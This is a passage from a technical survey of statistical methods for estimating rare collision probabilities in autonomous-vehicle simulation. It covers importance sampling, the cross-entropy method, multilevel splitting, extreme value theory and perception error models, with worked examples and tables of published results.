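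### Plain sampling

The simplest method is to draw *N* rollouts from the base distribution, count the *k* dangerous ones and report *k*/*N*. Each rollout is like the toss of a very biased coin, so the standard error of *k*/*N* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*N*). Dividing by *p* gives the relative error:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

The expected number of dangerous events is *Np*, so the precision of the estimate depends on how many events the tester sees. With *p* = 0.00002 and 100,000 rollouts, the tester expects two events and a relative error of 71%. There is a 14% chance of seeing no events at all. Reducing the error to 10% requires 100 events, or 5 million rollouts.

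O'Kelly and colleagues could simulate driving at up to 30 times real time on each processor. If a 2-kilometre drive lasts two minutes, simulating 5 million of them would take one processor more than seven months. Simulations of a camera-based system ran about 15 times slower. Safer systems also take longer to test, because a car that crashes a tenth as often needs ten times as many simulated drives for the same precision.

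### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws scenarios from a proposal distribution *Q* that makes failures common, then weights each one to correct for this. If *Q* produces a scenario fifty times too often, each occurrence counts as one fiftieth. With *p*₀ and *q* for the two densities,

$$p = \int \mathbf{1}[f(x) \le \gamma]\,\frac{p_0(x)}{q(x)}\,q(x)\,dx, \qquad \hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w(x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[f(x_i) \le \gamma], \qquad w = \frac{p_0}{q}$$

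where the bold 1 equals one for a dangerous rollout and zero otherwise. The estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average, as long as *Q* can produce every failure that the base distribution can.

A toy case shows how much this can save. Suppose a single disturbance follows a standard normal distribution, and the car crashes whenever it exceeds 4. The crash probability is about 0.0000317, so plain sampling needs about 3.2 million draws for a 10% error. If the tester draws instead from a normal distribution centred at 4, half the draws end in a crash, and a draw at *x* has the weight

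$$w(x) = \frac{e^{-x^2/2}}{e^{-(x-4)^2/2}} = e^{8-4x}$$

A crash at 4 therefore counts as 0.000335 of a crash, and a crash at 5 as 0.000006. The squared relative error depends on the average squared weight:

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{E_Q\big[w^2\,\mathbf{1}[x>4]\big]}{p^2} - 1\right), \qquad E_Q\big[w^2\,\mathbf{1}[x>4]\big] = e^{16}\,P(Z > 8) \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-9}$$

where *Z* is a standard normal variable. The average squared weight is 5.5 times *p*², so a 10% error takes 4.5/0.01, or about 450 draws. That is seven thousand times fewer than plain sampling needs.

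If the car also crashes whenever the disturbance is below −4, the true probability doubles to 0.0000633, but the proposal centred at 4 practically never produces a draw below −4. The tester still gets an estimate near 0.0000317 with an estimated error of about 10%, and cannot tell from the data that half the crashes are missing. The estimate is still unbiased in theory, because about one draw in 10¹⁵ would land below −4 and its weight of more than 26 billion would correct the average. But any experiment that someone could actually run would give about half the right answer.

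A tester who knows about both regions can centre half the draws at 4 and half at −4, and 450 draws are again enough. For a tester who doesn't, a common precaution is to take some of the draws, say 10%, from the base distribution. This prevents any weight from exceeding 10, but the tester would still need about 300,000 draws to expect one from the region they missed. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) describes a method that first spreads a mixture of bell curves over the failure regions to cover them, then refines the mixture.

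*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) applies a mixture proposal to a simple model of adaptive cruise control. Its estimate quickly converged to 0.00845, the failure probability estimated from 100 million plain draws. But failures this common are easy to estimate, since plain sampling would reach a 10% error in about 12,000 draws.

The ideal proposal distribution generates only failures, in the proportions in which they occur under the base distribution. Every draw then has a weight equal to the failure probability *p*, so one draw would give *p* exactly. Constructing this proposal requires already knowing *p*, so practical methods try to approximate the ideal proposal.

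To estimate the expected harm from collisions, a tester can multiply each rollout's weight by the harm done in it. The ideal proposal then favours severe crashes. A proposal built to produce any crash may generate mostly light contacts, which would give a good estimate of the number of crashes but a poor estimate of their harm.

### The cross-entropy method on a simulated highway

The cross-entropy method improves a proposal in rounds. In the toy case with one crash region, the first round draws from the standard normal distribution, and the most dangerous 1% of draws lie above 2.33. Their average is 2.67, so the next round draws from a normal distribution centred there. More than 1% of those draws exceed the real crash threshold of 4, so the method now uses that threshold. It reweights the crashes to match the base distribution, which gives an average of about 4.23, and centres the proposal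 there. After two rounds, the proposal is close to the best one of its kind.

O'Kelly and colleagues estimated the probability of a collision by running simulations, each defined by more than 400 randomly drawn numbers. They simulated about 2 kilometres of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with the ego vehicle and five others. They modelled the other drivers with generative adversarial imitation learning, in which one network drives while another is trained to distinguish its driving from recorded human driving. They trained several such drivers and fitted a distribution to the 404 weights in the networks' last layer, so that each draw gave a slightly different driving style. The remaining numbers set the vehicles' starting positions, headings and speeds.

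The experiments covered two driving systems, one that relied on lidar and one that steered from camera images and used lidar to control its speed. For each threshold on time to collision (TTC), the tables give the estimated number of dangerous events per million rollouts, with standard errors.

| Lidar system | TTC 0.14 s | 0.15 s | 0.19 s | 0.20 s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain, 1.3 million rollouts | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 80.6 ± 7.9 | 1,330 ± 32 | 1,860 ± 38 |
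| Plain, 100,000 | 20 ± 14.1 | 100 ± 31.6 | 1,320 ± 115 | 1,850 ± 136 |
| Cross-entropy, 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 66.1 ± 15 | 1,080 ± 95 | 1,640 ± 140 |

| Camera system | TTC 0.22 s | 0.23 s | 0.24 s | 0.25 s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain, 50,000 rollouts | 113 ± 46 | 206 ± 62 | 432 ± 90 | 675 ± 113 |
| Cross-entropy, 50,000 | 58.7 ± 18 | 130 ± 29 | 190 ± 31 | 452 ± 135 |

The estimate of 20 ± 14.1 corresponds to the earlier example of two events in 100,000 rollouts. O'Kelly and colleagues report that the cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The benefit was greatest for the rarest events, and the standard error was no smaller than with plain sampling at the easiest threshold in each table.

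These comparisons don't count the rollouts used to learn the proposal. For the lidar system, learning took 500,000 rollouts (100 rounds of 5,000), five times as many as the final estimate. Plain sampling with all 600,000 rollouts would have had a standard error of about 4.5 per million at 0.14 seconds, half that of the cross-entropy estimate. The camera system's simulations were slower, and the researchers' computing budget allowed only 20,000 rollouts for learning. Even with those 20,000 rollouts added, plain sampling would have had about twice the standard error of the cross-entropy estimate at 0.22 seconds.

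The learned proposal distribution produced scenarios in which other vehicles boxed in the ego vehicle and those behind it drove 20% faster. It also produced many sideswipes, partly because O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the ego vehicle to the edge of the other one, so it is still above zero when the two vehicles touch.

Suppose the ego vehicle is 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, and the gap is closing at 5 metres per second. At the moment of contact, the TTC is half the vehicle's length divided by the closing speed for a frontal crash (2.25/5 = 0.45 seconds), and half its width divided by that speed for a sideswipe (0.9/5 = 0.18 seconds). A threshold of 0.22 seconds therefore includes the sideswipe but misses the frontal crash. Two of the study's example videos have a minimum TTC of 0.23 seconds, but only one shows a crash. The estimates are therefore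 not collision probabilities, and they favour sideswipes, which are often less severe than frontal crashes.

The estimates apply only to dense traffic, because all the vehicles start within the same 40-metre stretch of road. To estimate a collision rate for highway driving in general, a tester would also need to know how often traffic is that dense.

### Learning from weaker versions of the system

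The cross-entropy method needs a score that shows when a rollout came close to failing. Uesato and colleagues developed a method for tests that record only whether the system failed. They trained a network to predict the probability of failure from the starting conditions, which in their driving test were the shape of the track. A well-trained driver fails too rarely to provide enough examples, so they used records from earlier in its training, when it crashed more often.

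To search for a failure, the researchers drew many tracks at random and ran the driver on the one the predictor rated most dangerous. This method found a wall collision in a median of 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. It was about 27 times faster in computing time, including the five minutes needed to train the predictor.

To estimate the probability of failure, they used the predictor to build a proposal. A track doesn't determine the outcome completely, because the same driver may crash on one attempt and not the next. If *F*(*x*) is the true chance of failure on track *x*, the variance depends on

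$$\int \frac{p_0(x)^2\,F(x)}{q(x)}\,dx$$

which is smallest when *q* is proportional to *p*₀√*F*. A track that is 100 times as likely to cause a failure should therefore appear ten times as often, relative to the base distribution. In practice, the tester draws an ordinary track and accepts it with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure rate. Each result then gets a weight proportional to one over that square root. The weights keep the estimate unbiased even if the predictor is poor, as long as it never gives zero to a track on which the driver can fail.

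The method needed 750 rollouts to come within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed 11,000. This 14-fold gain is much smaller than the nearly 200-fold gain in finding one failure, because an estimate has to account for every kind of failure.

The method assumes that weak and strong versions fail in related ways. If early versions hit the wall on sharp bends and the final version does so only on the sharpest, the predictor still identifies the tracks where the final version is most likely to crash. But training may also have introduced a new fault on gentle bends. The predictor would rate those tracks safe, so the proposal would seldom sample them and the estimate would usually be too low, as in the toy case with two crash regions.

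As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain sampling alongside their method and using the plain-sampling estimate if it finds at least several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing. Plain sampling would expose a common new fault but could miss a rare one.

The same approach can help a developer choose between software versions. In a second test, a simulated humanoid robot had to stay standing. Random testing found no failures in 36 of 50 versions, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

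### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones. With falling thresholds *L*₁ > *L*₂ > … > *L*ₖ = *γ*, and *L*₀ set at infinity,

$$p = \prod_{j=1}^{K} P\big(f(X) \le L_j \,\big|\, f(X) \le L_{j-1}\big)$$

In one version, the tester runs *N* scenarios from the base distribution, sets the first threshold at the median score and replaces the safer half with copies of the rest. The tester then makes small random changes to the copies using Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard procedure for drawing from a complicated distribution. The procedure rejects any change that takes the score back above the threshold and accepts the others at rates that preserve the proportions of the base distribution. Each time the tester repeats these steps with a new threshold, the probability of a scenario scoring below the threshold halves.

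This method resembles the evolutionary searches described earlier, except that its rules for accepting changes let the tester calculate a probability. Fifteen halvings give a collision probability *p* of 1/2¹⁵, or about 0.00003. If the copies become independent of each other, each halving adds 1/*N* to the squared relative error, where *N* is the number of scenarios, so 1,500 scenarios give an error of √(15/1,500), or 10%. If every copy needs ten random changes, each with its own rollout, the total is about 106,500 rollouts, compared with 3.3 million for plain sampling. For a fixed relative error, the number of rollouts grows with the square of the logarithm of 1/*p*, rather than with 1/*p*.

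In *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha used splitting to test OpenPilot, a commercial driver-assistance system, on simulated highways. They estimated one failure every 1,250 miles, using about a hundredth of the simulations that standard methods would need.

At that rate, the more than 10 million miles that OpenPilot had driven by then would have produced at least 8,000 failures, yet Norden and colleagues note a lack of publicly discussed incidents. The human drivers who supervise the system may have prevented most of the crashes, or the simulated traffic may have been more dangerous than real traffic, but the simulation can't show which explanation is right.

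Splitting can keep several kinds of failure because its first scenarios come from the whole base distribution. In the toy case with two crash regions, some draws start on each side of zero, and scenarios from both sides can survive to the end, although one side may die out by chance if there are few scenarios. Norden and colleagues acknowledge that the number of scenarios and how freely random changes move them between regions limit which failures the method can find. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* adds that the levels, and the steps that copy and change scenarios, often need careful design.

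Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, replaced the hard thresholds with a gradual penalty:

$$\rho_k(x) = p_0(x)\,\exp\!\big(-\beta_k \max(0,\, f(x) - \gamma)\big)$$

When *β*ₖ is zero, scenarios follow the base distribution. As *β*ₖ grows, safe scenarios become less likely until only failures remain. Because the penalty is smooth, the method can use the gradient of the safety score to find changes that make a scenario more dangerous. It therefore needs a simulator that supplies gradients, or a simpler model that approximates them.

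In *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness*, Zaker, Blom and colleagues (2024) used splitting to estimate the risk of very rare collisions between two simulated automated cars moving into the same middle lane from opposite sides. One car could abort if it noticed the other in time, and the researchers varied how close the other had to be for this to happen.

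| Awareness range (relative units) | Splitting | Plain sampling |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1.5825 | 0.000191 | 0.000180 |
| 1.6275 | 0.0000864 | 0.000079 |
| 1.6725 | 0.0000076 | 0 |
| 1.7 | 0.0000029 | 0 |
| 1.7375 | 0.00000054 | 0 |

The two methods agree at the settings where plain sampling produced collisions. Plain sampling produced none at the third setting, but its results look like counts out of a million runs, and a million runs should have produced seven or eight collisions there. Increasing the awareness range by 10% cut the risk about 350-fold, so even a precise estimate would be of little use to a tester who knew that range only to within 10%. The cars followed simple equations and contained no neural networks. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025) has since adopted the scenario as a benchmark for comparing methods.

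### Choosing disturbances step by step

In a long rollout with a new disturbance at every step, the weight is a product of one ratio per step, so it varies enormously. If the proposal shifts each of *T* independent standard normal disturbances by *δ*, the logarithm of the weight has standard deviation *δ*√*T*. With *δ* = 0.5, one standard deviation changes the weight by a factor of about 150 over 100 steps, but only 2.7 over four steps.

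Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, make the proposal depend on the current situation. A small network looks at the positions and speeds at each step and chooses the distribution for the next disturbance, so it can intervene strongly when this matters and leave the disturbance almost unchanged otherwise. The weight of a rollout is

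$$w = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{d(x_t \mid s_t)}{q(x_t \mid s_t)}$$

where *s*ₜ is the situation, *d* the ordinary distribution of disturbances and *q* the proposal. Rollouts made while the network is learning also count towards the estimate, so learning has no separate cost of the kind that the highway comparison left out.

They tested the method on four simulated systems with 50,000 rollouts per trial. The table shows the average and spread of the relative error over ten trials.

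| System | True probability | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Inverted pendulum | 0.0000196 | −39% ± 99 | −54% ± 5 | −4% ± 6 |
| Car at a crosswalk | 0.0000590 | +15% ± 36 | −22% ± 11 | −2% ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.0000223 | +30% ± 55 | −18% ± 50 | −5% ± 27 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 0.0000659 | +39% ± 88 | +63% ± 175 | +6% ± 10 |

The pendulum is a real counterpart of the toy case. It can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy proposal pushed it in only one direction. Its estimates were about half the true value and varied very little. At the crosswalk, the cross-entropy proposal sent the pedestrian into the car's path in many loosely related ways. The state-dependent proposal often slowed her down, which kept her in front of the car for longer.

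The "true" probabilities are estimates from 10 million plain rollouts. The pendulum fell in about 196 of them, which leaves an error of about 7% in its estimate, so the remaining 4% bias on the pendulum could be chance. The car at the crosswalk used the simple Intelligent Driver Model, so these results do not yet test a neural driving system.

Dense reinforcement learning, introduced in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (Feng et al., 2023), also concentrates on critical moments. The learner controls the vehicles surrounding the one being tested. Most steps of a drive are uneventful and add only noise to its training, so the method removes them and joins the critical steps together. If the surrounding vehicles behave normally except at critical moments, only a few ratios enter the importance weight, which keeps the weight from varying too much.

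*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) cites dense reinforcement learning among the evidence that learned methods can actively expose failures. Estimating a probability also requires a proposal distribution that covers all the failures, and a rule that wrongly labels a moment uneventful could leave some out. *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity* (2025) lists two newer studies from 2025. One uses dense reinforcement learning to generate adaptive test environments, and the other uses adaptive Markov chain Monte Carlo to speed up tests of black-box driving systems.

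Other researchers use a more flexible proposal distribution. A normalizing flow is a network that transforms a simple bell curve into a complicated distribution whose density, needed to compute the weights, is still easy to calculate. *Flow to Rare Events* (2024) uses one as a proposal for estimating collision rates and reports that it reduces the number of tests needed.

### Extrapolating from near misses

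Extreme value theory comes from statistics, and traffic engineers use it to estimate crashes from near misses. It needs no proposal and can use recordings of real traffic. The tester collects every encounter with a TTC below some threshold *u*, such as 1.5 seconds, and fits a generalized Pareto distribution to how far below it they fall. This distribution suits the extreme values of a wide range of processes. The fitted probability that an encounter reaches a TTC of zero, which is a crash, is

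$$P(\text{crash} \mid \text{TTC} < u) = \left(1 + \frac{\xi\,u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

where *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape of the tail. If the expression in brackets is zero or negative, the probability is zero.

Suppose 100 hours of video show 20 encounters below 1.5 seconds, and *σ* is 0.3 seconds. If *ξ* = −0.1, the probability of a crash is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001 per encounter, which gives 1.7 crashes a year. If *ξ* = 0, the probability is *e*⁻⁵, which gives about 12 crashes a year. The result is about 30 a year if *ξ* = 0.1 and zero if *ξ* = −0.2. Twenty encounters are too few to determine which value of *ξ* is right, which helps explain why the early intersection study in Indiana had such wide uncertainty.

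Choosing the threshold is also difficult. A strict threshold leaves few encounters to fit, while a loose one includes ordinary driving, to which the theory doesn't apply. *Bayesian hierarchical non-stationary hybrid modeling for threshold estimation* (2025) studies how to make this choice. *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024) fits extreme value models to data from Waymo's sensors, and *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026) applies the approach to simulated intersections. The 2026 study cites evidence that extreme value models predict crash numbers better than regression models, which have the added drawback of needing crash records to fit.

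Extrapolation also assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses. If an automated car crashes because it never detected the other vehicle, its ordinary near misses contain almost no information about that failure. (The next section covers chains of perception errors.)

### Checking an estimate

Weighted estimates can look much more precise than they are. One check is the effective sample size, calculated from the weights of the dangerous rollouts alone:

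$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size equals the number of dangerous rollouts when all the weights are equal, and is close to 1 when one weight is much larger than the rest. In the toy case with one crash region, 450 draws produce about 225 crashes, with an effective sample size of about 80.

The cross-entropy results for the camera system show a warning sign of this kind. At 0.24 seconds, the relative error is 17%, about what plain sampling would give with 37 events. At 0.25 seconds it is 30%, equivalent to only 11 events, even though every rollout that counts at 0.24 seconds also counts at 0.25. The error probably rose because a few rollouts between the two thresholds had very large weights. These would be scenarios that are fairly common in the base traffic but that the proposal seldom produces.

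The effective sample size can be high even when the proposal misses a region of failures, because a region with no draws contributes no weights. The tester should therefore also learn the proposal several times from different starting points, and compare the failures each one produces as well as the estimates. On the pendulum, a proposal that produced only left falls and another that produced only right falls would give similar estimates, both about half the true value.

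Testers can also compare the estimate with plain sampling at an easier threshold, where dangerous events are common enough to count. In the toy case with two crash regions, about 45 of 1,000 plain draws fall above 2 or below −2. The estimate from the proposal centred at 4 would be only about 23 per 1,000, and the gap should make the tester suspicious.

The highway estimates don't fully pass this check. For the lidar system at 0.19 seconds, the cross-entropy estimate is 1,080 per million, against 1,330 from the large plain sample. For the camera system at 0.24 seconds, it is 190 against 432. Both cross-entropy estimates are about 2.5 standard errors below the plain ones. Some disagreement is expected among eight comparisons, but seven of the eight cross-entropy estimates are below the best plain ones. Estimates at neighbouring thresholds share rollouts, so the eight comparisons amount to far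 fewer independent tests. Still, the proposals may have missed some of the less extreme events. Even full agreement would not rule out missing a type of failure that appears only at the harder threshold.

None of these checks tests the base distribution, which can matter more than the sampling method. In the toy case with one crash region, the crash probability is 0.0000317 when the standard deviation of the disturbance is 1, but 0.000138 when it is 1.1 and 0.0000044 when it is 0.9. A 10% change in either direction therefore produces estimates that span a 31-fold range, whereas 450 well-chosen draws reduce the sampling error to 10%.

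O'Kelly and colleagues learned their drivers from data but chose the distributions of starting positions and speeds themselves. A tester can find out how much such choices matter without new simulations. The same rollouts serve for a different base distribution *P*₀′ if the tester recalculates each weight as *p*₀′(*x*)/*q*(*x*), though the effective sample size needs checking again. Sinha and colleagues point to a stricter approach, which reports the highest probability of failure over a whole set *𝒰* of plausible base distributions:

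$$\sup_{P \in \mathcal{U}} P\big(f(X) \le \gamma\big)$$

The result depends on how wide the set is. If it allows every scenario to be up to twice as common as in *P*₀, the worst case is at most 2*p*. That margin would be too small in the toy case, where raising the standard deviation to 1.1 makes a disturbance of exactly 4 about 3.6 times as likely. Data are scarcest for rare scenarios, so the set should allow larger errors for those scenarios than for everyday traffic.

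## Adding measured perception errors to the simulation

A collision probability estimated in simulation depends on how often perception fails in the simulation, and a network may fail more or less often on rendered images than on real ones. In *RECAST* (2026), the same planner with the same background avoided collisions in 22.2% of runs with one method of rendering the other vehicles and in 63.0% with another. The trucking study described earlier added random position errors instead of rendering images, but it took the size of those errors from a specification.

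A perception error model (PEM) is a statistical model of when and how perception errs, which the tester fits to the real network's results on real recordings. In simulation, it replaces both the sensors and the perception network. It takes the true list of objects, removes some, misplaces others, and passes the result to the planner. This also saves computation, since Innes and Ramamoorthy estimate that a simulation needs about ten times as much computation when it renders and processes images. The method doesn't suit an end-to-end model that never produces a list of objects.

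### Building the model

The tester first matches the network's detections to labelled objects. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, replayed the nuScenes recordings through Apollo's perception software and allowed matches up to 10 metres apart. This limit affects the whole model because a detection 9 metres from the true position counts as a found object with a large position error, whereas under a stricter limit it would count as a miss and a false detection.

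The next step is to choose the variables that predict errors. Piazzoni and colleagues used the object's position relative to the car and how much of it was visible. They divided the surroundings into 30-degree sectors and 10-metre rings, with four levels of visibility for each cell. Within a cell, they estimated how detection changes from one labelled frame to the next:

$$a_{kl} = \frac{n_{kl}}{\sum_m n_{km}}$$

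Here *n*ₖₗ is the number of times state *l* followed state *k*, where 0 means missed and 1 means detected. If a cell contains 200 misses and another miss follows 150 of them, the chance that a miss continues is 75%. For detected objects, a bell curve describes the errors in distance and angle.

The model needs seven numbers for each cell, but many cells contain few objects. Piazzoni and colleagues therefore adjusted each estimate towards those of the neighbouring cells, most strongly where data were scarce. The nuScenes labels come only twice a second, so the model can't measure how often the software loses an object for less than half a second.

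The tester then checks calibration on recordings that were not used to fit the model. Among objects to which the model assigns a 5% chance of a miss, the real network should miss about 5%. Holding out whole drives is best because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Small calibration errors can greatly distort the estimated crash risk when a crash requires many misses. If the model's miss probability is half the true value in each of 20 frames, and misses are independent between frames, its probability of missing all 20 is about a million times too low.

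Finally, the tester inserts the PEM between the simulator and the planner. The PEM is valid if the car behaves as it would with its real perception system. Piazzoni and colleagues point out that checking this for a model fitted to real data requires physical tests. The comparison is easier inside a simulator. *Perspectives on the System-level Design of a Safe Autonomous Driving Stack* (2022) describes a PEM that missed objects in CARLA in much the same way as the lidar detector it replaced, but used less computation.

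Piazzoni and colleagues compared PEMs for a front camera, for lidar, and for all the sensors together, with 500 runs in each of three scenarios. With lidar or all the sensors, the car always stayed more than a metre from the obstacle. With the camera alone, it came within a metre of a jaywalking pedestrian in 99.2% of runs. The camera PEM detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its position errors were so large that the planner did not predict the collision. Some of those errors may be false matches that the 10-metre limit allowed.

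### A braking test in CARLA

Innes and Ramamoorthy combined a PEM with importance sampling to estimate the probability of a rare crash. They first trained YOLO-V3, a network that finds objects in camera images, on KITTI. They then recorded whether YOLO had found each of 37,498 labelled objects, and trained a small network to predict this from 14 numbers describing the object's type, position and rotation, and how much of it was hidden.

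In pairs of one detected and one missed object, taken from data left out of its training, the PEM gave the detected object the higher chance of detection 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The 14 numbers therefore account for only part of the detector's behaviour. Innes and Ramamoorthy assume that the PEM is well calibrated.

The test is the braking scenario described earlier, in which the cars start 15 metres apart at 70 km/h and a gap below 2 metres counts as a crash. It lasts for 100 steps of 0.05 seconds each, and the front car brakes abruptly at the end of the road. The ego vehicle applies its emergency brakes whenever the PEM reports an obstacle within 10 metres, and these detections are the only random part of the simulation.

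A fixed proposal made the detector miss the front car half the time at every step. The adaptive proposal used a small network to set the chance of a miss based on the gap between the cars. The network trained for ten rounds of 100 runs each, learning from the few most dangerous runs in each round. The weights varied so much that a handful of runs would have dominated the learning, so Innes and Ramamoorthy raised each weight to the power 0.1, which turns a 10²⁰-fold difference into a 100-fold one. The final estimate used the original weights.

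| Sampling method | Runs | Crashes | Estimated crash probability | Average negative log-likelihood of crashes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Plain | 10,000 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Fixed proposal | 100 | 77 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 200 |
| Fixed proposal | 1,000 | 748 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 178 |
| Adaptive proposal | 100 | 52 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 42 |

### Why the estimates differ so much

With 100 runs each, the two proposals give estimates 33 orders of magnitude apart, although both use correct weights. The fixed proposal adds misses even when the cars are far apart and a miss has no effect. Suppose the real chance of a miss is 1% and only ten of the 100 steps matter. In the other 90, the fixed proposal produces about 45 needless misses. Each miss multiplies the weight by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each detection multiplies it by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98, so together these steps multiply it by

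$$0.02^{45} \times 1.98^{45} \approx 10^{-63}$$

The 90 steps have no bearing on the crash, so the factor should average 1. But under the fixed proposal, that average depends on runs with hardly any needless misses, and fewer than one run in 10²³ has two or fewer such misses. With any practical number of runs, the estimate will almost certainly be far too low. Increasing the runs from 100 to 1,000 raised the estimate 18,000-fold, which shows that it had not converged.

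The adaptive proposal left detection almost normal at safe distances and lowered it only as the gap became dangerous. The last column of the table gives the negative log-likelihood, which is lower for crashes that are more probable under the PEM. A difference of 158 means that the adaptive proposal's crashes are about 10⁶⁹ times as likely as those from the 100 fixed-proposal runs. An average of 42 is about what nine missed detections would give if each had a probability of 1%.

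The adaptive proposal found more likely crashes, which is good evidence that its estimate is the better one, but not that it found every way to crash. Checking with plain sampling is impractical, since a 10% error would take about 2 × 10¹⁶ runs. Choosing the estimate with the smaller relative standard error would have been a mistake. With 100 runs, the standard error was 18% of the estimate for the fixed proposal and 76% for the adaptive one.

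The choice of safety score made little difference to the result. The lowest gap during the run gave 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵, a score that averages over the run gave 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁵, and a smoothed cumulative score gave 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵. Sampling error could explain these differences. However, the runs ranked as most dangerous differed between scores, because the averaging score gave more weight to runs in which the gap stayed small for longer. This changed the proposals in the early rounds, so the choice of score could matter more to a tester who can run only a few rounds.

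### Misses that persist

A more serious weakness of the 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ estimate is that the PEM draws each step's detection independently, given the object's type, position and visibility. Innes and Ramamoorthy illustrate how rare this makes crashes, using the example of a detector that runs at 20 frames a second, misses 1% of frames, and has to miss an obstacle for a full second to cause a crash. The probability of 20 independent misses in a row is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰.

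Real misses tend to persist because their cause persists. A dark car against a dark background is still dark a twentieth of a second later. A simple model lets a miss follow another miss with probability *r*, while keeping the overall miss rate at *m*:

$$P(20 \text{ misses in a row}) = m\,r^{19}$$

With *m* = 0.01, the results are:

| Chance that a miss continues (*r*) | Average length of a gap in detection | Probability of missing a given second |
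|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% (independent) | 0.05 s | 10⁻⁴⁰ |
| 50% | 0.1 s | 1.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80% | 0.25 s | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% | 0.5 s | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |

All four detectors miss 1% of frames, but the last one misses every frame in a full second about once in 740 times. Although the values of *r* are invented, the same objection applies to the braking estimate, which assumes that misses are independent. With a 1% miss rate, the probability of nine misses in a row is 10⁻¹⁸ if they are independent, but about 0.004 if each miss has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame.

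Even this model treats all vehicles alike. If one vehicle in 10,000 is invisible to the detector, perhaps because of an unusual shape, the probability of missing a vehicle for a full second is at least 10⁻⁴, although such vehicles add only about 0.01 percentage points to the miss rate.

How many missed detections are dangerous depends on the rest of the car. In a case described in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker loses a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. The tester therefore needs the probability of 14 misses in a row. *The missing link* (2021) proposes a formula that relates single-frame errors to such sequences. The formula has a separate version for each condition, because a condition such as rain can cause the same error in frame after frame.

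Simulations with Apollo support the emphasis on long gaps. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues (2020) varied the share of frames in which the car detected a vehicle ahead and the length of the gaps in detection. Raising the share above about 75% did not prevent any more collisions, while the length of the gaps had a much larger effect. Brief losses can also be dangerous. When the tracker repeatedly lost a jaywalking pedestrian and treated her as a new object, the car could not estimate her speed and failed to brake, much as in the Tempe crash.

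The PEM that Piazzoni and colleagues later fitted to nuScenes uses transition probabilities to model how errors persist. They also describe two earlier models that reproduce errors over time, one based on a hidden Markov model and the other on a recurrent generative network. Both used the same private dataset, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison between them.

### Weather and false detections

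Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that their PEM leaves out weather, time of day and reflections from the road. Averaging over weather can hide most of the risk. Suppose a detector misses 1% of frames in clear weather and 30% in fog, and fog makes up 2% of driving. The average miss rate is 1.58%, which gives a probability of about 10⁻³⁶ for 20 independent misses. Treating the two conditions separately gives

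$$0.98 \times 0.01^{20} + 0.02 \times 0.3^{20} \approx 7 \times 10^{-13}$$

Nearly all of this comes from the fog, even though misses are independent within each condition. Speed can have a similar effect. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) derives a tolerable rate of perception misses from a target failure rate for the vehicle, assuming that misses don't depend on speed. It notes that this assumption may not hold, and that a faster car also needs to detect objects farther away.

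Neither the braking PEM nor the nuScenes-based one can produce a false detection, because each only alters objects that exist. In the braking test, a phantom obstacle would mostly make the car brake sooner, so omitting phantoms probably does little to lower the estimate. But if another car were close behind, needless braking could cause a crash that the simulation would not show.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) added phantoms and five other kinds of error to simulated crossings of an intersection without traffic lights. They compared 9,661 runs with errors against 8,695 without. Phantoms, missed detections, blind regions, delays and drifting angles all significantly raised the odds of a collision. Drift in a straight line reduced the distance to other vehicles but didn't significantly increase collisions. The errors weren't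 drawn from a measured distribution, so the results can help a tester decide which errors to include in a PEM, but they don't show how often those errors occur.

### Designing for imperfect perception

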